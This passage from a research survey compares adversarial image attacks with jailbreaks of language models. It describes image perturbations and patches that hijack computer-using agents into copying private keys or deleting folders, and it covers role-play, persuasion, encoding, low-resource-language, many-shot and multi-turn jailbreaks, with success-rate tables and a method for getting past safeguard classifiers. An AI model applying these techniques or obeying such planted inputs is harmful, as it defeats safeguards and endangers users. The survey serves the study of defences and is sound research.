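Circuit breakers also use a norm, but to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, not to limit the attacker. Because the method trains on harmful outputs rather than particular attacks, its developers hoped it would work against attacks they hadn't seen. In their tests, it cut the average success rate of a range of attacks by close to 90%, with little loss of general ability. Adaptive attackers did much better, and in 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, including circuit breakers.

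Adversarial training on images has a better record. The accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 has held up within its perturbation limit, whereas no model-level defence for text has a comparable figure that later attackers failed to reduce. This is partly because the image claim was so narrow. It was 45.8% accuracy against pixel changes of up to 8/255, which doesn't cover rotations, while a claim to resist jailbreaks covers anything a person might type.

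### Larger models and longer reasoning

On the whole, size alone has made little difference to how well models resist attacks, even though bigger models understand requests better. *HarmBench* compared models from 7 to 70 billion parameters in six families and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggests that the differences come from training methods and data. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and reached the same conclusion. It also found that the ranking of models depended on how the researchers measured success.

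Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Their largest models were roughly a thousand times the size of the smallest. Size alone again did not consistently improve robustness. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, but more computation, and they were often more robust to attacks that differed from those in training. Attackers still had the advantage at the sizes tested. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore its earlier success rate by less than doubling its own. But the trend favoured larger models, so the researchers thought defenders might eventually gain the advantage.

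The image results are similar. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, larger networks with ordinary training resisted one-step attacks somewhat better, but networks withstood strong attacks only after adversarial training, which worked far better on large networks than on small ones. Bartoldson and colleagues later found that earlier record-holding models had been too large for the amount of data they used. In both fields, adversarial training seems to work better on larger models, but size doesn't replace the training.

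Language models can also spend more computation on each answer by reasoning before they reply. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI reasoning models more time to reason, without adversarial training for the tasks tested. In many cases the success rate of attacks fell towards zero. Extra reasoning helped less when it was unclear what the rules forbade, which matters for jailbreaks. Attackers could also try to make the model reason less or spend its reasoning on something irrelevant.

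Extra computation at answer time has not worked well as a defence for image classifiers. Adaptive attacks defeated several defences that altered the picture before classifying it. Those defences usually applied a fixed procedure, whereas a language model that reasons about a request can compare it with its instructions, which is closer to how a person would spot a trick. This may be an advantage of language models, but it does not come from adversarial training on images.

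### Classifiers trained on synthetic attacks

Companies can also leave the model as it is and train separate classifiers to check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic described such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier screens the user's prompt, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

The training starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content that are allowed, such as ordinary chemistry, and the kinds that are forbidden, such as chemical weapons. A language model uses the list to write many example prompts and replies. Software then produces variations, including translations and rewrites in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers also train on harmless examples so that they don't block every mention of a chemical. If a new threat appears, the company can change the list and generate new data.

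Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. A judge model decided whether an answer was detailed enough by checking how many of the topics in a rubric it covered and whether it gave concrete steps. This is a stricter test than checking for a refusal. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version of the system, and none found a universal jailbreak.

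That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved one cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total trying to break it. Four got through all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

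*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor. The original output classifier checked only the reply, so an attacker could get the model to write something that looked innocent out of context, for example by agreeing on code words beforehand. The new one evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it. To save computation, a lightweight first stage checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more computationally intensive classifier. The system also uses probes, which are very simple classifiers that run on the model's activations.

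With these changes, the system used one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the full conversation classifier on everything. It refused 0.05% of real traffic. After more than 1,700 hours of further testing, the researchers reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks. Failed attacks are weaker evidence than a proof, and stopping universal jailbreaks is less demanding than stopping every jailbreak. But universal jailbreaks matter most if the aim is to prevent someone from getting a long series of answers about building a weapon.

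These classifiers owe little to norm-bounded research. Training them on attacks made for the purpose is adversarial training in a loose sense, but there is no ε, and the basic recipe doesn't search for the worst input against the current weights at every update. Xhonneux and colleagues put methods that train on a prepared collection of attacks in a separate category, because the attacks don't adapt as the model learns. Spam filters were learning from such collections long before 2013. The classifiers also have advantages that the image setting ruled out, because attackers can't see their weights, and the company can ban accounts and retrain the classifiers when someone gets through.

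## Pixel perturbations against models that accept images

Attacks on text take a lot of computation, mainly because the attacker has to replace whole tokens. Many language models now also accept images, which an attacker can change in small gradient steps, so the search method used against image classifiers carried over almost unchanged. The limit on the size of the perturbation is harder to carry over, because it was meant to keep the image's correct label the same, and a jailbreak has no correct label.

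### How a picture enters a language model

Most open models that accept images follow the same design. An image encoder, usually a version of CLIP (a network trained to match pictures with captions), turns the picture into lists of numbers. A smaller network, the projection, converts these into lists of the same length as token embeddings. The language model receives the results, called soft tokens, alongside the embeddings of the user's words:

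pixels → encoder → projection → soft tokens → language model → probability of each next token

Every step from the pixels to the loss is a smooth calculation, so software can compute how the loss changes with each pixel. A soft token also doesn't have to match any entry in the vocabulary, so the attacker never has to round a small change to a real token.

Saving the picture as a file still rounds each pixel to a whole number. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues found in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) that this rounding could make an attack fail. They fixed this by adding random noise, about the size of the rounding error, at every step of the search.

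Images also give the attacker far more choice than text does. MiniGPT-4, an open model unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-4, turns a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 32 soft tokens. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) counted about 10¹²⁸ possible texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are at least 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures of that size.

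### Two experiments from 2023

After their text attacks mostly failed on the chatbot Vicuna, Carlini and colleagues attacked models that add an image encoder to a similar chatbot. They started from random noise and used projected gradient descent to make the model open its reply with a chosen toxic phrase. They set ε so high that it didn't restrict the search. The attack succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4.

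Carlini and colleagues saw no inherent reason to keep the changes small, and reported their sizes only to show how easy the attack was. The changes were small anyway, with an average L2 size between 0.86 on LLaVA and 3.91 on LLaMA Adapter. By comparison, changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 12 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The harm was also small. For example, when asked how to get away with murdering a neighbour, one attacked model suggested starting by finding the neighbour's house.

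Qi and colleagues wanted a single picture that would work with any harmful request. They collected 66 sentences insulting a gender, a race and humanity in general, and searched for the picture x that would

minimise the sum of −log P(sentence | x) over the 66 sentences

They ran 5,000 steps of projected gradient descent on MiniGPT-4, starting either from a photograph of a panda, with a limit on the L∞ change, or from random noise with no limit. They then paired each picture with 40 harmful requests and read ten replies to each. These are the shares of replies that complied:

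| Added input | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered panda | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Panda, limit 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Panda, limit 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Panda, limit 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Picture with no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
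| 32 tokens of text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The 66 sentences contained no instructions for crimes, yet the pictures made the model more likely to give such instructions. The model was already fairly easy to misuse, since it complied with half of the requests about violence when it was shown an ordinary picture of a panda. The last column is the least reliable. Its figures are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that it covers only three requests.

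The text attack used the search method from *AutoPrompt* and took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack, with weaker results. Qi and colleagues warned that better text searches might narrow the gap, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient appeared soon afterwards.

### What the limit did

With perturbations limited to 16/255, the attack achieved 88% of the gain on violence that it achieved with no limit, but only 24% of the gain on disinformation. In a larger automated test with 1,225 prompts, the share of toxic continuations rose from 34.8% with the ordinary panda image to 53.6% at 16/255 and 67.2% at 64/255. Removing the limit gave no further increase, with a share of 66.0%.

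The limit on perturbation size was a useful measure of how little the attacker needed to change, but it doesn't restrict a real user, who can upload a square of coloured static because nobody else will see it. Carlini and colleagues noted that a malicious user has no need for stealth, while a third party who plants material for someone else's assistant might face stricter constraints. Qi and colleagues concluded that defences which assume small perturbations no longer apply to jailbreaks. Many of those defences also assume a fixed list of labels, which a chatbot doesn't have.

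They had more success with a defence that adds noise to the picture and then uses an image generator to restore it. This brought toxic continuations close to the level for the unaltered panda, and sometimes below it. But they didn't test it against an attacker who knew about the cleaning step, and they thought it might fail.

### Images planted for computer-controlling agents

An agent that operates a computer takes a screenshot, passes it to a model, and carries out the clicks or commands in the model's reply, so anyone who can get a picture onto the screen can supply part of the model's input. The user may be looking at the same screen.

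In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents built on Meta's Llama 3.2 output a complete malicious program that would either fill the computer's memory or open a pornographic website. They hid L∞-limited perturbations in a desktop wallpaper and in an image posted on the social network Bluesky, altering about a seventh of the screenshot.

A patch made for one request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair, but never on a different screenshot. Optimising patches over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together took 20,000 steps or more. These patches worked every time on new requests and new screenshots when the model always chose its most likely token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled tokens at random. They were less reliable when the agent reached the post partway through a task, working 42% to 67% of the time on new screenshots when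 the model always chose its most likely token.

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced the attack to its effects on the computer. They tested five open models by placing a patch optimised for each one on web pages they controlled. The limit on pixel changes was about 32/255, four times the usual one. The patch was meant to make the agent open a terminal during a harmless task and run a command, such as one to copy the user's private login key or delete a folder.

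Across 600 cases, the models produced the attacker's text in 84.5%, the agent's software accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the attacker's intended change happened in 20.3%. For the most vulnerable model, the change happened in 56% of cases. Another model produced the text every time, but the attack never caused damage. If the evaluation had measured only the models' output, that model would have ranked as the worst.

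The patches' success also depended heavily on their position. In a separate test, one patch worked in 11 of 12 attempts at the position used in training and in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions. A new advertisement or a different window size could disable such an attack.

### Robots

Some robots are controlled by models that turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked one of these models, OpenVLA, in simulation. The model failed every task with an optimised patch on the robot's arm, and about 75% of the time with patches that resembled small objects in the scene.

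These figures are hard to interpret because Yan and colleagues gave no failure rate for unaltered images. The model failed 48% of the time with unoptimised Gaussian noise and 85% of the time with scattered black and white pixels, so it may simply have been fragile.

The patches were also visible, so they don't support the idea that attackers need faint changes. Someone who can stick a patch on a robot's arm could sabotage the robot in simpler ways, just as someone who can reach a stop sign can knock it down. Yan and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which changes in brightness or lighting affected robots. Those studies seem more useful as tests of reliability than as models of an attacker.

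### Whether image jailbreaks transfer

All the successful attacks on agents used the weights of the model under attack. An attacker who wants to reach strangers' agents often won't know which model they run. Aichberger and colleagues made one patch that worked on three versions of Llama 3.2 but failed on a fourth. The main difference between the fourth and one of the other three was that the fourth had not been further trained to follow instructions.

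*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether image attacks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. The researchers optimised pictures to make a model give harmful and useful answers, and another language model scored the results. The pictures always worked on the models used to make them, usually within 500 steps, but almost never on others. Sharing an image encoder or a language model didn't help. Optimising a picture on eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, but didn't improve transfer either.

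In these experiments, images transferred only between near-copies of the same model. When two models had the same starting weights and one had some additional training data, an image made on the first raised the second's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Optimising an image on eight models this similar to the target could bring the target's score near the maximum. Even then, the image failed if the target had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

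Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that there may be so many possible images that the search easily finds one that exploits details peculiar to the attacked models. There are far fewer possible 20-token text suffixes, so one that works on several models may be more likely to exploit something they share. If this is right, constraining the image more tightly might help the attacker by making it work on more models. This explanation is a conjecture, and it doesn't account for why perturbations transfer well between image classifiers.

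Other studies report more transfer, but of a limited kind. Qi and colleagues found that a picture made on MiniGPT-4 raised toxic continuations on a version of LLaVA from 9.2% to 17.9%. A picture made on LLaVA itself raised them to 52.3%. Rahmatullaev and colleagues optimised pictures on three models at a time and tested them on a fourth. They did this once with a single target phrase and once with several:

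| Unseen model | No attack | Picture, one phrase | Picture, several phrases | Universal text suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 26.6% |
| Llama | 2.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen | 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 40.1% |
| LLaVA | 18.5% | 31.4% | 32.2% | 33.2% |

The pictures clearly transferred only to LLaVA, which was already the least safe of the four. A text suffix of the kind Zou and colleagues developed did better on every model. These results are closer to Schaeffer and colleagues' findings than the paper's claim of cross-model transfer suggests.

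### Closed models

Perturbations transfer to closed commercial models when the attacker only wants the model to misdescribe a picture. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists 2023 success rates for an image attack of 22% on Google's Bard and 45% on OpenAI's GPT-4V. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports an average success rate of 77.1% on ten leading commercial models. On six of them, the average rose from 47.7% at a perturbation limit of 8/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. Success here appears to mean a changed description, not a jailbreak.

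*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the ordinary web versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5. All three described an altered image of a panda as a dog, and mentioned elephants when describing an altered image of a pizza.

Changing a model's description of a picture is close to the original image attacks, because the picture has a correct description that the limit on the perturbation is meant to preserve. The attacker can change the description by moving the picture's encoding towards that of another object. Different encoders may represent objects in partly similar ways, which may explain why these attacks transfer between models better than jailbreaks, where the attacker has to control the language model through its particular connection to the encoder.

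There is much less evidence on jailbreaking closed models with faint perturbations. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of jailbreaks that combine images and text, reports a success rate of 49% on GPT-5.5 in one set of tests. That figure covers several attack strategies and doesn't show how much pixel changes contribute.

A wrong description of an image can cause harm if an agent acts on it. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) used perturbed images to make agents exceed a price limit. Attacks made using one open model worked on GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time, and attacks made using two or more worked 41% to 45% of the time. In a preliminary test on image encoders, the attack worked 82% of the time against CLIP but 39% to 52% against three others, which suggests that it partly exploits how CLIP in particular represents images.

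### Typed text and the missing scenario

An attacker can also type instructions into the picture. Aichberger and colleagues cite work showing that pop-ups can easily distract agents and that instructions written by people can hijack even agents built on leading models. They argue that perturbations are harder to detect, because filters are getting better at catching malicious text. But neither they nor the *AgentHijack* team compared a perturbation with typed instructions in the same place, so it isn't known which works better.

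An attacker can put typed text in an image without having the model's weights. Any model that can read may understand the text, and moving it a few pixels shouldn't matter. People and filters can read it too, but if an agent works unattended, the attacker only has to worry about the filters.

This is still closer to a realistic need for faint perturbations than anything in the 2018 critique. The attacker has a motive, the victim may be watching, and the easier option risks discovery. But whoever posts a wallpaper chooses the picture, and nobody has an original to compare it with. The wallpaper is therefore a non-suspicious input in the critics' scheme. It has to look like a normal wallpaper, which could be a very strange abstract painting, but it doesn't have to stay within ε of any particular image.

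A dishonest seller trying to fool shopping agents fits the old rules better. The seller can't start from just any picture, because the photograph has to show the product for sale and human shoppers will see it too. But even this seller could retake the photograph with different lighting or a different background. Those changes are far larger than ε, and no shopper would find them odd.

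## Jailbreaks written by people

The people who jailbroke the first chatbots only had to type, whereas adding a faint pattern to a picture takes software and usually the model's weights. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a study that found 131 communities, on sites such as Reddit and Discord, where people shared jailbreaks. If small perturbations were a good model for later attacks, they should help explain these jailbreaks too, though the two seem at first to have little in common.

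### The main kinds

Role-play jailbreaks, including requests set inside a story, exploit the model's training to follow instructions. The same role-play template works for many requests and can be any length, so there is no original input to measure its distance from, as there is with a perturbed image.

Some jailbreaks use persuasion to give the model a reason to comply. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including appeals to authority, logic and emotion. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite plain harmful requests using a chosen technique. Within ten tries, the rewrites succeeded on more than 92% of requests to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each rewrite must still ask for the same thing, which limits how far it can move from the original request, but every word can change and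 no norm measures that distance.

A user can also write the request in a rare language, or in an encoding such as Base64, which turns text into what looks like random letters and digits. The model may understand the request but fail to refuse it, even though it would refuse the same request in plain English. The new request has the same meaning as the original but is very far from it when measured in characters.

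Splitting takes two forms. The user can break a sensitive word into fragments and ask the model to join them, which hides the word but leaves the request in one prompt. The user can also divide a task into harmless questions and combine the answers, as in Glukhov and colleagues' ransomware example. In the second form, no single input contains the harmful request, so there is no single input to compare with that request.

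In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with a harmless question and moves towards a forbidden one over many turns, building each turn on the model's last reply. Each step may be small, but there is no limit on how far the attacker can move in total.

An attacker can also fill the prompt with a long fake conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then ask the real question at the end. This exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. The number of fake exchanges measures the size of the attack, but unlike the size of an image perturbation, it is not a distance from an original input.

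### Two ways that safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why these attacks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, the user might tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. Training rewards the model for following a harmless instruction like this, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after such a phrase. Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches automatically for prompt text that will produce the same kind of opening.

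The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from far more varied text before safety training than during it, so it has abilities that its refusal training never covered.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on 32 harmful requests, which they took from the companies' own safety tests, and labelled the replies by hand. These are some of the success rates:

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
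|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase | 22% | 0% |
| Instruction to begin with "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that forbid the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| AIM, a popular role-play template | 75% | 0% |
| A combination of several methods | 94% | 81% |
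| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The controls directly below the second and fourth methods test whether the content of the instruction matters. It clearly does for the rules about refusals. The evidence for the agreeable phrase is weaker, because 22% and 6% are only 7 and 2 requests out of 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Base64 attack provides better evidence for mismatched generalisation. It succeeded on only 3% of requests to the less capable GPT-3.5, which usually could not interpret the encoded text. GPT-4 could, and this made it vulnerable to the attack.

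Claude resisted every role-play attack, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so. The training did not protect it against other kinds of attack. Claude also refused a harmless request when it was placed in the role-play templates, much as the R2D2 model later refused harmless requests in the chat format.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, found the same mismatch in natural languages. They translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4. It answered fewer than 1% in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. It answered 79% of the requests in at least one of four low-resource languages. Much of that comes from having four tries, since the combined rate would be 84% if each language succeeded independently of the others. The combined rate for four widely used languages, including Mandarin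 and Arabic, was only 11%. Base64 now worked for only 0.2% of requests, which suggests that OpenAI had dealt with it.

Role play and persuasion seem to exploit competing objectives, while rare languages and encodings seem to exploit mismatched generalisation. Gradual escalation and long runs of examples could exploit either, because models tend strongly to continue what came before and developers mostly train refusals on short conversations. Neither explanation fits splitting a harmful task into harmless questions, because a model that answers each question is doing what its developer wanted.

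This scheme is flexible enough to fit almost any successful attack after the fact. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and says the causes of jailbreaks are still poorly understood. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm it only indirectly, because the companies keep their training methods private.

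### How success grows with the number of examples

Jailbreaks that use long runs of examples are the easiest kind to study quantitatively. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues said they were looking for a "fruit-fly" of long-prompt attacks, the same comparison Goodfellow had made for small perturbations. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models they tested give malevolent answers to a personality questionnaire.

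The loss on the harmful reply followed a power law. With n examples,

average of −log P(harmful reply) = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting point, α the speed of learning from examples, and K a floor. If a short reply has C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, one example gives a loss of 8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.03%. With 16 examples the loss is 2 and the probability 14%, and with 256 the loss is 0.5 and the probability 61%.

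To work against long prompts, a defence would have to lower α, not just raise C. If safety training doubles C, the attacker needs four times as many examples to get back to 61%. If it cuts α to 0.1 instead, 256 examples give a probability of only 1%. Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised C but left α about the same, even when the training included this attack, so the defence works only on short enough prompts. Larger models also had a higher α, so attacks on them needed fewer examples.

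Adding a warning before and after the user's text worked much better, cutting the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%. Anil and colleagues had not yet measured how the warning affects the model's usefulness on ordinary tasks.

An attacker who wants dangerous information usually can't write examples that contain it, but examples about subjects other than that of the final question also worked, as long as they were varied. Attackers can also generate the examples with a model that has no refusal training, as Anil and colleagues did.

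Later work supports the basic result. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on a small Llama model, and *PANDAS* (2025) raised the attack success rate on the same model above 60% with 64 examples. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found that adding a long stretch of harmless text after the request also makes attacks more successful. Length can therefore weaken refusals even without a harmful pattern to copy, which suggests that mismatched generalisation is part of the cause.

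### People against automated attacks

The best-known comparison of human and automated attacks is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the company Scale AI. The paper tested four defended versions of Llama 3 8B on 240 harmful requests. Up to three experienced testers tried each request through a chat window, with 30 minutes each and no information about the others' attempts. An attack succeeded only if human reviewers and then GPT-4o judged the reply harmful. The automated attacks, which included Greedy Coordinate Gradient and PAIR, had a single turn each.

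| Defence | People | Any of six automated attacks | Best automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DeRTa, which trains the model to refuse partway through a reply | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| Cygnet, a commercial system that uses circuit breakers | 70.4% | not tested | not tested |

Cygnet's developers had reported that every automated attack within this threat model had a 0% success rate against the finished system. A low success rate for automated attacks was clearly a poor guide to how well the defences would work against people.

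Why people did better is less clear. About 92% of their successes took more than one turn, while the automated attacks had only one, so the result combines the advantages of a human author and a longer conversation. An automated attack that escalates over several turns existed, but its code wasn't public at the time. People also cost orders of magnitude more. Li and colleagues warned against treating the figures as a direct comparison between people and automated attacks.

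The published dataset contains 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations, or about five prompts each. The testers' comments show that they used each refusal to work out what the defence reacted to. When certain terms made the model with circuit breakers produce gibberish, they gave those things new names and carried on. A trick based on reversing meanings worked well on DeRTa but hardly at all on latent adversarial training, where testers found other methods that worked.

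### Public contests

Contests measure what large numbers of people can do, although most recent ones concern AI agents and include a lot of prompt injection. In the largest, held in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Every model failed at least once on every forbidden behaviour. Attacks typed directly to the agent, the closest to jailbreaks, succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for instructions planted in other material. Common tricks included fake system instructions and fake reasoning in which the model appeared to have already approved the request.

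The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most models failed on nearly every behaviour within ten attempts. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models transferred especially well. But in tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, image jailbreaks almost never transferred between models. A plausible reason for the difference is that written attacks rely on something many models share, such as deference to system instructions.

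*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than those from 2025, but they aren't comparable because the attacks also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply. The number of successes rose almost linearly with the number of attempts, with no sign that people were running out of ideas.

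Layers of defence slow people down. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which about 98% of 217 active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several defences.

### Newer models

Many of the attacks that worked in 2023 now fail. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three of Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests. Software ran all the attacks, but several copied methods that people had invented. An attack counted as successful only if at least four out of five judge models from different companies agreed that it was.

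| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates: encodings, splitting, stock role play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasion, one rewrite per request | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (only some categories of request) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Tree of Attacks | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The test applied six fixed templates to each request. Even if each of the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 had come from a different request, the templates would have worked on only 1% of requests. Wei and colleagues had expected that more capable models would be vulnerable to ever more encodings. Safety training seems to have caught up, at least for the well-known encodings.

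Persuasion has remained more effective, and the newest of the three models was the most vulnerable to it. Part of that increase may have occurred because Franco used a newer model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that models also differ in which persuasion techniques work on them.

Franco also recalculated the rates without the attempts that got an empty reply, which were 44% of the total for Fable 5. Tree of Attacks then succeeded in 10.1% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5 had done better against this attack mostly because it returned empty replies more often. But an empty reply to a harmful request is a good result for safety, so the original figures seem the fairer measure of protection.

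### Whether jailbroken models keep their abilities

A jailbreak is of little use if the model's answers are poor. Wei and colleagues counted any reply on the right topic as a success, whatever its quality. Anthropic's testing programme is stricter and counts a jailbroken reply only if it scores at least half as high as a reply from a model without safeguards, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

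In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic directly measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. They wrapped multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, in 28 jailbreaks and compared the models' accuracy with their accuracy on the plain questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers, and 19 used ciphers. The losses are relative, so a fall from 60% to 40% would be a loss of a third. On average, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when given the most time to reason.

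Ciphers account for much of the difference, because weaker models often can't decode them. Role play and other methods without a cipher lowered the performance of every model stronger than Haiku 4.5 by less than 10%. Performance fell more on questions that required more reasoning than on questions about facts. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training performed 40% worse when working as an agent, so jailbreaks may still be a real handicap on long tasks.

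The strongest attack in the study, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, was automated. It searches for text to put before a question so that a safeguard classifier lets the exchange through, and it needs only black-box access. It got 92% to 100% of exchanges past Anthropic's deployed classifiers on three models, and it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. One elaborate cipher got past the classifiers 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

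Researchers working on image attacks had no reason to ask this question, because an attacker in their setting wants the classifier to make an error. A jailbreaker wants the model to do a forbidden task well.

### Whether these attacks had a counterpart

Handwritten jailbreaks had counterparts in earlier research. The categories that Gilmer and colleagues proposed in 2018 covered attackers with as much freedom as jailbreak writers have. A translated request resembles their example of a pirated boxing match, because all the data changes but the content survives. One of the encodings that Wei and colleagues tested replaces letters with similar-looking digits, much as spammers distorted words to get past filters.

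If a developer adds a safeguard classifier, an attacker needs a message that the classifier fails to flag but the main model can still interpret, much as a spammer needs one that passes the filter but makes sense to the recipient. Wei and colleagues argued for this reason that safeguards should be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is even closer to the original image attacks, because it targets a classifier, keeps the question unchanged, and searches for an addition that changes the classifier's output.

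Human authorship doesn't separate the two kinds of attack very well either. PAIR and Tree of Attacks automatically produce readable prompts. Models also wrote the persuasive requests and the long runs of examples in the experiments that made those two methods known. Software can now use most of the techniques people use, though people still do better in some settings, as the crowd did against a single automated run in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

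The main difference from image attacks is that many jailbreaks depend on the model's understanding. An attacker can't give an ordinary image classifier a reason to change its answer, agree on new names for things with it, or show it 256 wrong answers and have it continue the pattern. These methods can also work better on more capable models, as Base64 encoding did on GPT-4 and long runs of examples did on larger versions of Claude. Image research offered no way to search for a good argument or a convincing story, so attackers took their methods from social science, online forums and eventually language models. The claim that jailbreaks have no counterpart in image research is therefore mostly right for persuasion, gradual escalation and long runs of examples, but mostly wrong for encodings and attacks on safeguard classifiers.

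## Explanations of adversarial examples and of jailbreaks

Adversarial images and jailbreaks could share a cause, even though some jailbreaks have no counterpart in image research. If they do, research on image classifiers would help explain language models even where the attacks look different. Researchers have proposed several explanations for each weakness but have not agreed on one for either. An explanation of adversarial images extends to jailbreaks only if it correctly predicts something about them. Whether it extends may differ between suffixes found by a computer search and prompts that people can read.

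### Small changes that add up

When Szegedy and colleagues first reported adversarial examples, people suspected that deep networks were too irregular, with outputs that jumped sharply between neighbouring inputs. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks were too close to linear, so that many small effects added up.

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by weights with an average size of 0.02 and adds up the results. An attacker moves every value by 8/255, or about 0.0314, in whichever direction raises the score for the wrong label. Each change shifts the score by only about 0.0006, but together they shift it by

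ε × average weight × number of values = 0.0314 × 0.02 × 3,072 ≈ 1.93

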